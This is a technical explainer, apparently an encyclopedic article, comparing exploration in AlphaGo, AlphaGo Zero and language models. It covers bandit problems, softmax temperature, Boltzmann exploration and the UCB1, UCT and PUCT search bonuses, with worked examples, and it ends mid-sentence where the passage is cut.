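# Exploration in AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and language models: temperature, search bonuses and the pull of pre-training data

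## How Go programs and language models choose what to try

In machine learning, exploration means trying actions that don't look best, to find out how good they are. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best so far. A system that learns from its own results needs both, because it collects evidence only about the actions it tries. A Go program that never plays a certain opening move will not learn whether the move wins games, and a language model that never attempts a certain kind of proof cannot earn a reward for one.

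AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, and large language models, which write text one token at a time, all have a policy, which is a probability distribution over the next action given the situation. In Go the situation is the board and the action is a move, while in a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is a token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. Training aims to increase the reward, a score such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. What a system tries depends on its policy, how it draws from that policy, and whether anything steers it toward options it has neglected.

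### Two slot machines

The standard example is a gambler facing two slot machines, a set-up called a two-armed bandit. Suppose one machine pays a coin on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and the gambler does not know which is which. She pulls each machine once, then plays greedily, always pulling the machine with the higher average payout so far.

This usually works. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the good machine pays on its first pull and the bad one does not, and she never pulls the bad one again. But with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good machine fails and the bad one pays. She then pulls the bad machine forever, because its one payout keeps its average above zero, while the good machine's average stays at zero because she never tries it again. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the same odds, with 0.01 as a lower bound because a tie after the first two pulls can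 also leave her stuck on the bad machine.

More play does not help her, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows why in a more general setting. In its proof, if a few early samples mislead the learner about every arm except a "decoy", and the decoy's average reward then stays close to its true value, greedy play picks the decoy forever. The learner is right about the decoy, but it never corrects its mistakes about the other arms because it has stopped pulling them and gets no new data.

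A longer trial period at the start helps less than it seems to. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner tries both arms a fixed number of times before it turns greedy. The most obvious failure is that an arm pays nothing in every opening trial, and this becomes exponentially less likely as the number of trials grows. However, the exercise asks for a proof that the chance of greedy play never returning to one of the arms is at least proportional to the gap between their average payouts.

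Exploring also costs coins. If the gambler picks a machine at random on one pull in ten, she will eventually escape the trap. But half of those random pulls go to the bad machine, which costs her about 40 coins in every 1,000 pulls, even long after it is clear which machine is better. A gambler caught in the trap loses about 800 coins per 1,000 pulls, but few gamblers are caught. Greed can even be sensible when there are many arms and little time. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* defends it in that setting, where a greedy player gets some exploration "free" from the number of arms.

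### Undirected and directed exploration

The gambler's random pulls don't depend on what she has already seen. In the early 1990s Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, called this kind of exploration undirected, and criticised it because the learner spends most of its time in places it already knows well. Directed exploration uses a record of the learning so far to favour actions the learner has taken less often or less recently, or whose results it has predicted badly.

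Thrun and Moller compared the approaches on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle by either of two equally good paths. With purely random actions, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller it learned found neither path. With almost pure exploitation, it crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one path. When a second network estimated where the robot's model of the world was least accurate and steered the robot there, it crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both. This is a toy problem. Thrun and Moller noted that their method tries to visit more or less everything, and many problems are too large to cover even once. Those problems need some notion of relevance to narrow the search.

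A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. In both cases, a policy learned from data can indicate which actions are relevant. An action's prior is the probability the policy gives it before search or further training has tested it.

These systems use both undirected and directed exploration. Softmax temperature, a number that divides a network's scores before they become probabilities, is undirected. Raising it flattens the distribution and makes unlikely actions more common, whether or not they have been tried before. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls the effect on language models "broader but undirected exploration". The Go programs also use directed exploration, through a bonus that shrinks as the search returns to the same move. Ordinary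 sampling from a language model includes no such bonus, but researchers have tried adding one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several attempts, including bonuses modelled on bandit algorithms and bonuses for answers unlike the model's previous ones.

The effect of exploration also depends on when it happens. During training, the result of a try changes the network, so one lucky discovery can affect every later game or answer. While choosing a single move, a program can examine thousands of continuations and play one move without changing the network. Similarly, a language model can write sixteen answers to a question so that a user can keep the best, but the model doesn't change unless someone trains it on the outcome.

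### The two Go programs

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* describes how Silver, Huang and colleagues built AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a policy network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. A copy of this network then improved through self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves from won games more probable and its moves from lost games less probable.

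The team also used the games to train a value network, which predicts the winner from a given position. They first tried training it on whole human games, but it memorised them, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a million positions from the same few games contain much less information than a million from separate games. Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the two errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

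To choose a move in a real game, AlphaGo combined its networks in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each branch, the search followed the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and an exploration bonus. The bonus was proportional to the move's prior probability, which came from the network trained on human games. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that the search had visited most.

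*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to start from. It began with random weights, so it played randomly at first. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the prediction of the winner. In its first training run, which lasted about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations before each move.

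The larger change was that AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of those simulations. AlphaGo's self-play training used no search, whereas AlphaGo Zero used search to choose each move in self-play. After each batch of games, its network learned to match the search's move probabilities and predict the winner. The search results therefore improved the policy that guided later searches.

### Language models

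A language model's training starts much as AlphaGo's did. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Before any reinforcement learning, it is called a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it hasn't yet been trained to prefer good continuations.

In *The Era of Exploration*, Jiang (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the model samples some attempts, and training then makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. If no attempt is good, there is nothing to reinforce. This is a serious constraint in long answers because, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete twenty steps without error in about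 12% of attempts, and fifty steps in about 0.5%. Jiang's view is that most of the compute for exploration is spent in advance, during pre-training, which makes good continuations likely enough to be sampled at all.

The source of the reward depends on the task. Software can check a program or a formal proof, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It needs no human labels. No such check exists for a letter of condolence. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use people's choices as a proxy. Lambert describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a model to follow a user's instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train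 a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Finally, they have the language model generate new answers, score these with the reward model, and train the language model toward higher scores.

### How far the parts correspond

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A move | A move | A token |
| First policy | Learned from human games | Random | Learned from text |
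| Source of reward | Game result | Game result | Human choices (RLHF) or a program's check (RLVR) |
| Learned judge | Value network | Value output of its single network | Reward model in RLHF |
| Tree search | When choosing a move in play | In training and in play | Not in ordinary sampling |

Much of this comparison comes from *Planning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that discussed late-2023 speculation about adding tree search to language models. The post compares the reward model to the value network and treats each answer shown to a human rater as a single search simulation that starts from the user's prompt and has no exploration bonus.

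Reward models resemble value networks less than they seem to. A value network predicts the result of a game, which the rules of Go determine, so every finished game tests the prediction. A reward model's score takes the place of a result, because people cannot compare all the answers that training generates. If the reward model overrates some style of answer, training will push the language model toward that style, and the mistake can last until someone collects new human choices. A commenter under the post argues that the tree of possible games contains everything about Go, so a Go program can turn computing power directly into new data. Most questions people ask language models have no comparable simulator.

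Systems also differ in how much they learn from a successful experiment. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, gives the example of two evenly matched players who play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 to 49 because of a single better move in one game. Training that rewards every move in the winner's games makes that move hard to distinguish from thousands that carry no information. Jang says reinforcement learning on language models mostly works this way, and so did AlphaGo's self-play stage, where the final result set the reward for every move. AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a separate target for each position, so the network can retain a good discovery more easily.

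### Four claims

Near its end, *Planning in LLMs* compresses its comparison of exploration into one short paragraph, in a part that its author calls "a bit out there". The paragraph makes four claims:

1. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and language models can all adjust their exploration through softmax temperature.
2. The two Go programs can also explore more by scaling up the bonus in their tree search.
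3. Exploration in AlphaGo and in language models has a bias toward the pre-training data.
4. A higher temperature would produce more varied data for RLHF, but the reward model would then need more data to train well.

The first two claims are about mechanisms and can largely be settled from the published algorithms. AlphaGo Zero applies its temperature after the search has finished, to the number of times the search visited each move, whereas a language model applies it to the network's raw scores before choosing each token.

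The third needs evidence about behaviour. The post supposes that AlphaGo Zero saw more varied positions than AlphaGo because no expert games biased its early search, but includes no measurements of either program. A bias toward human data would not necessarily be a defect, since a learner choosing among 250 moves or 50,000 tokens has to ignore most of them.

The fourth claim is the one that concerns cost. Sampling at a higher temperature costs nothing extra, while every additional comparison takes a person's time. The post gives no experiment or figure for how many more comparisons wider sampling would require, and its wording conflates how much the answers differ with how hard it is to learn which of them people prefer, although one could change without the other.

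## Softmax temperature: definition, uses and limits

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and language models all have a setting called temperature, as the LessWrong post claims, but it acts on different numbers in each system. AlphaGo's published description is unclear about whether the setting widened or narrowed the search.

### The formula

A policy network gives each possible action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

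p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of action i, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all actions. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1.

Suppose three actions have scores of 4.5, 2.2 and 0. At τ = 1, the exponentials are about 90, 9 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At τ = 1.5, the scores shrink to 3.0, 1.47 and 0, and the exponentials to about 20.1, 4.3 and 1, so the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. The most likely action loses about an eighth of its probability, and the least likely action becomes about four times as likely as before.

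| Temperature | First action | Second action | Third action | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.56 |

As τ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring action approaches 1. As τ grows without limit, all actions become equally likely, with probability 1/3 in this example and 1/50,000 for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, increases with τ. With natural logarithms, its rate of increase is the variance of the scores under the current probabilities divided by τ³, which is positive unless all the scores are equal.

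Raising each of the original probabilities to the power 1/τ, then dividing by the sum of the results, gives the same distribution without using the scores. A temperature of 1.5 is therefore equivalent to an exponent of about 0.67.

### Before the search, after the search, and at every token

AlphaGo applies its temperature before the search. The policy network trained on human games gives each move a probability, AlphaGo adjusts these probabilities with a temperature parameter of 0.67, and the search uses the results as its priors. AlphaGo then plays the move with the most visits, without a random draw.

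AlphaGo Zero applies its temperature after the search, to the number of times the search visited each move. It raises each count to the power 1/τ and divides by the sum of the results, which is the softmax formula with the logarithm of the visit count as the score. Suppose 1,600 simulations visit three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times. At τ = 1 the program plays them with probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%. At τ = 0.5 these become 93.5%, 5.8% and 0.6%, and as τ approaches 0 the first move becomes certain. A move with no visits has a probability of zero at any temperature, so changing the temperature only shifts probability among moves the search has already examined. AlphaGo Zero uses other methods to make the search examine neglected moves, including adding random noise to the priors at the start of each search.

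In self-play, Silver and colleagues set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, so that the program would meet a diverse set of positions, and close to 0 after that. If every position had the 75–19–6 split above, the program would choose the most-visited move 30 times in a row in only about one game in 5,600. The 25,000 games in each batch of self-play all started from an empty board, and the early randomness spread them over many openings. When the team tested a new network against the previous best in a 400-game match, they kept τ close to 0 throughout to get the strongest play.

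On a mailing list for Go programmers, Hendley (2017, *AlphaGo Zero self-play temperature*) asked why anyone would define a temperature only to give it two trivial values. Others on the list confirmed his reading of the two-step schedule and guessed that the team had tried intermediate values, or a gradual decline, and settled on the simplest version.

The paper also uses one symbol for both the probabilities that choose the move and the probabilities that the network learns to match. Read literally, this notation means that after move 30 the network would learn to give the most-visited move a probability of 100% and the others 0%. In a forum thread about an open-source reimplementation, *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, the developer calls the notation misleading and concludes that the network should learn the plain visit shares (75%, 19% and 6% in the example), whatever the temperature of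 play. He expected this correction to improve his program significantly.

A language model applies temperature to the logits at every token, usually with no search to check the choice. In the limit as τ approaches 0, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it has three equally likely ways to continue, and after "No" it has only one. Each "Yes" answer then has a probability of 20% and the "No" answer has 40%, but greedy decoding starts with "Yes". Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it favours the likeliest next token, even when that token doesn't lead to the likeliest answer.

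### AlphaGo's 0.67

In the first AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues call the 0.67 a "softmax temperature", both in the text and in their list of parameters, but they write it as a superscript on the policy, like an exponent. An exponent of 0.67 flattens the example probabilities to about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, whereas a temperature of 0.67 sharpens them to about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.001.

The difference matters most for rare moves. If the network assigns a move a probability of 1%, the move would enter the search with a prior of 3.9% under one reading and 0.12% under the other. The exploration bonus is proportional to the prior, so the move's initial bonus would differ by a factor of about 33.

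Some circumstantial evidence supports flattening. The developer of AlphaZero.jl reports, from a conversation with people who work on the chess program Lc0, that Lc0 has a separate temperature for its priors and that it should typically be above 1. An exponent of 0.67 would fit, since it corresponds to a temperature of 1.49. Silver and colleagues also suspected that the human-trained network guided the search better than the stronger self-play network because of the variety in human players' moves. They might well have wanted flatter priors for the same reason.

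The paper uses the word "temperature", whose standard meaning supports sharpening. The superscript could be just a label, like the subscript beside it, which identifies the network's weights. The paper also shows no step that rescales the probabilities, which would no longer add up to 1 if they were raised to a power. The human-trained network might have been too broad for the search, in which case sharpening would have helped. These points don't settle whether AlphaGo's adjustment sharpened or flattened the probabilities.

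### What temperature leaves unchanged

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options. The less likely of two tokens comes up more often as τ rises, but it stays less likely than the other at every finite temperature. If a network ranks a good move below a bad one, no temperature will correct the mistake.

Sampling with a temperature also keeps no record of past attempts. An action with a probability of 1% takes 100 draws to appear, on average, or about 25 at τ = 1.5 with the distribution in the table. Once it has appeared, its probability on the next draw stays the same, whether the result was good or bad, until further training changes it.

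A higher temperature gives equally unlikely options the same boost. If a clever step in a proof and a misspelling each have a probability of 1%, both become more common by the same factor. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature controls how widely a system samples from the distribution the model has already learned, without adding knowledge to it.

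Temperature adds randomness to individual tokens, which limits the kind of variety it can produce. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can write many versions of a solution that all follow the same high-level strategy. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found a similar limit in fiction. In a model trained to write varied stories, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 slightly increased the variety of names, styles and tones, but the range of genres hardly changed. Stories from a comparison model without that training were less varied at 1.2 than the trained model's stories were at 0.8.

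Changing the conditions under which a model answers can also make its answers more varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models think in various languages before answering, and took 15 samples per question. At a temperature of 1.0, mixing languages produced about as much variety as thinking only in English did at 2.0. Unlike temperature, the language of thought can reorder the options, because it changes the logits themselves.

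### Errors in long answers

A small chance of a bad token adds up over a long answer. Suppose the third option in the table is always a mistake. At τ = 1 it has a 1% chance at each token, so about 37% of 100-token answers (0.99¹⁰⁰) contain no mistake. At τ = 1.5 its chance is 3.9%, and only about 2% of answers contain no mistake.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways, because many unlikely tokens are harmless and a model can sometimes correct its own errors. But an early error can also make later ones more likely, since the text a model generates becomes part of its input.

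The example is also too optimistic, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of options rather than three. Suppose ten good tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and 49,990 bad ones share the remaining 1% equally. Raising τ from 1 to 1.5 increases the bad tokens' combined share to 44%, because there are so many of them, although each is still extremely unlikely. Real distributions are less regular, but the example shows why temperatures that look moderate can produce nonsense.

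Developers therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

If ten tokens are good, top-k sampling with k = 10 removes the whole tail at any temperature. But k is fixed, while the number of good tokens changes from one position to the next. When the only good token is the next digit in a calculation, k = 10 also allows nine wrong ones. When 30 words would do equally well, it excludes 20 of them.

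Top-p adapts better, but its result depends on whether it is applied before or after the temperature. With p = 0.95, it keeps exactly the ten good tokens at τ = 1. If the program first raises τ to 1.5, the good tokens hold only 56% of the probability, and top-p admits most of the tail to reach 95%. Applying top-p first and the temperature afterwards avoids this.

Other rules exclude tokens below a minimum probability, or adjust the temperature as the text proceeds. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a method that sets the temperature according to the entropy at each position, and reports that such methods generally do better than sampling from the unmodified distribution. But all truncation limits exploration, because an excluded token has a probability of zero. If the best continuation starts with that token, no number of samples will find it.

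*p-less Sampling* (2025) tested several truncation rules on a question-answering benchmark at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, and found that higher temperatures brought more variety but lower accuracy. Its own rule, which has no parameter to tune, gave less variety than most others at high temperatures but was more accurate for the same amount of variety. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which all decoding methods performed about equally when variety mattered most, but nucleus sampling was best when quality mattered more.

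### The best temperature depends on the number of attempts

A user who wants one answer may need a different temperature from a user who can check a hundred. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied this with four language models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2, and checked them automatically.

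Almost every question had a single best temperature, and the success rate fell as the temperature moved away from it. At τ = 0, if nothing else is random, a model always gives the same answer, so it succeeds either always or never. Zero is the best temperature for the questions it gets right at τ = 0. On the others, the success rate rises from zero to a peak at some positive temperature, then declines as the answers become incoherent. Many easy questions peak at a temperature just above zero, because a little randomness is enough to stop the model from always repeating its wrong answer.

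Orly and colleagues scored the models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability P, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − P)ᵏ. If a better temperature raises P from 1% to 2% on a hard question, the chance of success rises by one percentage point with a single attempt, but from 63% to 87% with 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, success is practically certain at either temperature. The best temperature for a given k therefore depends mostly on the questions that take roughly k attempts to solve, and these have, on average, a different best temperature from easier or harder questions.

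Spreading attempts over several temperatures can work less well than using a single compromise temperature. Suppose two questions each have a 10% success rate at their own best temperature and almost none at the other's, while a compromise temperature gives 6% on both. If 20 attempts are split evenly between the two best temperatures, each question gets 10 useful attempts and a 65% chance of success. With all 20 at the compromise temperature, each has a 71% chance. If the compromise gave only 4%, the chance would be 56%, and splitting would be better. Orly and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, splitting is better only if the best success rate is more than twice the compromise rate.

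In their data, questions of similar difficulty usually overlapped enough for one temperature to work for all of them. The best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but tuning the single temperature to k removed most of that advantage. These results concern a trained model, and temperature during training raises separate questions.

### Boltzmann exploration in theory

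Softmax has a longer history as a way to explore while learning. In bandit problems, this is called Boltzmann exploration: the learner pulls each arm with a probability proportional to exp(average payout / τ), and usually lowers τ over time. These averages change as evidence comes in, unlike a language model's logits between training updates.

The standard measure of success is regret, the total expected loss compared with always pulling the best arm. At a fixed temperature, regret grows forever. With the slot machines that pay on 90% and 10% of pulls, the gambler using τ = 0.2 chooses the worse machine on 1.8% of pulls even when she knows both averages exactly, and loses about 14 coins per 1,000 pulls as a result.

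*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) proved with a two-armed example that cooling too quickly can be worse. One arm always pays half a coin. The other pays a whole coin with a probability slightly above one half, say 60%, and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. Suppose the learner tries each arm once and then sets τ = 1/(4 ln t) in round t. In 40% of runs, the better arm pays nothing on its first pull, leaving its average at zero. Until the learner pulls it again, its chance of being chosen in round t is 1/(1 + t²), which is 10% in round 3 but about 1% in round 10. These chances shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the learner has a 68% chance of never returning to the better arm. In about 27% of all runs, the learner therefore pulls the worse arm forever, losing an average of a tenth of a coin per pull.

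Slower cooling avoids this problem but wastes more pulls. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that for near-optimal regret, τ has to fall at least about as fast as the gap between the arms' average payouts divided by ln t, even if the learner knows the averages perfectly. A smaller gap requires faster cooling, and the learner doesn't know the gap in advance. A schedule that keeps τ high for a trial period and then lowers it sharply can work, but only if the learner knows both the gap and the total number of rounds.

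The underlying problem is that softmax doesn't account for how accurately the learner has estimated each arm's average. Sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to every arm's score and choosing the arm with the highest total. The noise always comes from the same Gumbel distribution, so its typical size is the same for an arm pulled once as for an arm pulled 10,000 times, even though the first arm's average might be far off and the second's is nearly exact.

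Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore divide each arm's noise by the square root of its number of pulls. After 100 pulls, an arm's noise is a tenth of what it was after one pull, so a poorly tested arm is still tried sometimes, while a well-tested bad arm is chosen less and less. This turns an undirected method into a directed one. Regret then grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the gap need not be known in advance. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) gives a cruder method with a similar guarantee, which keeps ordinary softmax but interrupts it with phases of pure exploration.

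Sampling from a language model uses no counts, but these results don't necessarily make it a poor way to explore. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, show that plain softmax can do well when there are many good options. They assume that the chance of an arm's payout rate falling within a small distance of 100% is roughly proportional to that distance. For example, if 1,000 arms have payout rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 50 pay at least 95% of the time. If the learner is unlucky with one of them, many others remain. And when softmax strays from the arm that currently looks best, it usually lands on another good one, so the randomness lowers the total payout only slightly.

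With m arms and T rounds, regret under suitable cooling provably grows no faster than m + T/m, apart from logarithmic factors. Plain greedy play achieves the same rate. For 1,000 arms and a million rounds, both terms are 1,000, so the average regret per round is small.

Their simulations compared softmax at fixed temperatures with Thompson sampling, which takes uncertainty into account by drawing a plausible payout rate for each arm and pulling the arm with the highest draw. With 10 arms, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. With more than roughly 200 arms, in runs of 5,000 rounds, greedy play and low-temperature softmax did better because Thompson sampling used too many pulls on mediocre arms.

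Overman and Bayati suggest that reinforcement learning on language models may work for a similar reason. If the base model already gives good answers a reasonable share of its probability, sampling and reinforcing them may be enough, without a bonus for uncertainty. They present this as an analogy, since their model has independent arms and no prompts or token sequences. A question with many acceptable answers resembles their setting, while a proof that depends on one rare idea is closer to the two-armed trap.

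The analogy also depends on accurate initial estimates. In another simulation, Overman and Bayati gave the learners initial estimates with random errors, so the arm that looked best at the start probably wasn't. Greedy play and low-temperature softmax did poorly because they committed to the wrong arms. At high temperatures, the version of softmax penalized for departing from its starting policy did worst, because the penalty kept pulling it back toward the mistaken estimates.

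## The exploration bonus in Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike softmax sampling, Monte Carlo tree search counts its visits to each move. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero use this count to give a larger exploration bonus to moves with fewer visits. But the bonus also depends on the prior probability from the policy network, so a move with a very low prior can go unvisited for tens of thousands of simulations.

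### One simulation

The search tree starts from the current position, called the root. Each branch is a legal move and carries three numbers: its prior P, its number of visits n, and the average result Q of the simulations that passed through it. Results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.1 means winning about 55% of the time. One simulation has four steps:

1. Select. From the root, the search follows the move with the highest sum of Q and exploration bonus. It does the same for the opponent's reply, seen from the opponent's side, and continues until it reaches the edge of the tree.
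2. Expand. It adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network gives every legal move there a prior.
3. Evaluate. It estimates who will win from the new position.
4. Back up. It returns along the path to the root, adds one visit to each move on the way, and updates each average with the new estimate.

The two programs differ in how they evaluate and expand positions. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a quick game that a much simpler policy plays to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts. It also expands each new position immediately, whereas AlphaGo waits until the move leading there has had roughly 40 visits.

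AlphaGo runs many simulations at once, and they could all follow the same path. To spread them out, it counts three imaginary losses against each move a simulation passes through, then removes them when the simulation's result is known.

### From slot machines to trees

The bonus grew out of work on bandit problems. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a rule called UCB1. The gambler tries each machine once, and after that always pulls the machine with the highest value of

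average payout + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of pulls of that machine and N is the total number of pulls.

The second term comes from a standard theorem about averages. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n pulls falls more than a below the true mean is at most exp(−2na²). Setting a = √(2 ln N / n) makes this limit 1/N⁴, which is one in 100 million when N = 100. The machine's true mean is therefore almost certainly no higher than the sum of the two terms, which statisticians call an upper confidence bound.

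A machine can have a high bound because it pays well or because the gambler has hardly tested it, and pulling it helps show which. The logarithm also keeps growing, so a neglected machine's bonus rises until the gambler tries it again. This keeps her from getting stuck on the bad machine as the greedy gambler does. Even if the bad machine went on paying every time, she would return to the good one on the seventh pull under UCB1.

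Auer and colleagues proved that in N pulls, the gambler pulls a worse machine on average at most 8 ln N / Δ² plus about 4 times, where Δ is the gap between its mean payout and the best machine's. If two machines pay one coin on 90% and 10% of pulls, the gambler pulls the worse one on average at most 177 times in a million and loses at most about 142 coins by doing so. A gambler who picks at random on one pull in ten, and otherwise plays the better machine, would lose about 40,000.

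In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári extended the idea to trees by treating every position as a separate bandit problem whose arms are the legal moves. Their rule is called UCT. As Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, writes it, the search picks the move with the highest

Q + c · √(ln N / (1 + n))

where N now counts the visits to the position and the constant c sets the strength of the bonus. With enough visits, the search converges on the best move.

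UCT needs many simulations in Go. It has no information about untried moves, so it must visit each one before it can compare them, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. With 250 legal moves per turn, it takes 250 simulations to try each first move once and 62,500 to try every reply once, far more than the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero used.

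### PUCT

Rosin's work of 2011 offered a way to skip most of those visits. He studied bandits with a predictor, which supplies a recommendation about the arms before the first pull. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero use a neural network as the predictor, in a variant of his rule called PUCT:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

At the start, each move's bonus is proportional to its prior P. The denominator reduces a move's bonus each time the search visits that move, and the first visit halves it. The numerator grows with every visit to the position, which slowly raises the bonus of moves the search rarely visits. AlphaGo used c = 5. Silver and colleagues give no value for AlphaGo Zero, but they tuned its search settings automatically to maximise playing strength.

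Suppose a position has had 16 visits, so √N = 4, and c = 5:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | −0.05 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The search selects B, although A has the higher average value so far. If the new simulation returns a value of 0.35, B's average rises to 0.03 and its bonus falls to 1.03, and the search selects B again. If it returns −0.85, B's average drops to −0.21, and the search selects A next.

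Silver and colleagues call this sum an upper confidence bound in the AlphaGo Zero paper, but it isn't one in the sense of UCB1. Suppose two moves have each had 100 of a position's 10,000 visits. UCB1 would give both the same bonus, because their averages rest on the same amount of evidence. PUCT's bonus depends on the network's prior as well as the visit counts, so with c = 5 it is 0.50 for a move with a prior of 10% and 0.005 for a move with a prior of 0.1%.

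UCB1's bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, as the error of an average does. PUCT's bonus shrinks with the number of visits itself, and its numerator grows as √N instead of √(ln N). Weichart notes that nobody has published a complete proof for this form, and that researchers generally assume its designers found it by experiment.

PUCT never entirely stops visiting a bad move. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) use a bandit whose two arms return +1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and −1 otherwise. With equal priors, the number of visits to the worse arm grows in proportion to √N, where N is the total number of visits. At c = 1, the worse arm gets about 120 of the first 10,000 visits and about 1,250 of the first million. Under UCB1, its visits grow only with the logarithm of N.

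To make the bonus better reflect uncertainty, Weichart made part of it proportional to the spread of a move's past results. A move that always gives the same result then needs less testing than one whose results vary between wins and losses. On two-armed bandits with 400,000 pulls, this version lost less than ordinary PUCT in all three set-ups. He also trained networks on simplified Atari games with 64 simulations per move. The new rule did better on two games with random events and about equally well on the deterministic ones. But the prior still multiplies the whole bonus, so the change does little for a move the network has ruled out.

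### How long an unlikely move waits

The formula also determines when an untried move gets its first visit. Suppose every visit so far has gone to a favourite move with a prior of 0.4 and an average result of 0.1. Untried moves start with a value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, and c = 5. After N visits, the favourite's sum is 0.1 + 2√N / (1 + N), and an untried move with prior P has a sum of 5P√N.

If the untried move has a prior of 0.01, it overtakes the favourite after 54 visits and gets the 55th simulation. With a prior of 0.0001, this takes about 48,000 visits. A search of 1,600 simulations never reaches a move whose prior is below about 0.00075, even if that move would win the game by force, because the calculation doesn't depend on how good the move really is.

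The calculation gives every visit to the favourite, which has only 40% of the prior. In a real search, the moves that share the other 60% would take some of the visits. If moves holding nearly all the prior share the visits, and all have an average value of 0.1, the two waits grow to about 120 and 58,000 visits. The favourite's average value has a larger effect. At 0.5, the waits are about 170 and one million visits. At −0.1, they are about 29 and 334, because an untried move, with its assumed value of 0, then looks better than the favourite. The search therefore widens when the program seems to be losing and narrows when it seems to be winning.

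Raising c helps less than one might expect, because it also raises the favourite's own bonus:

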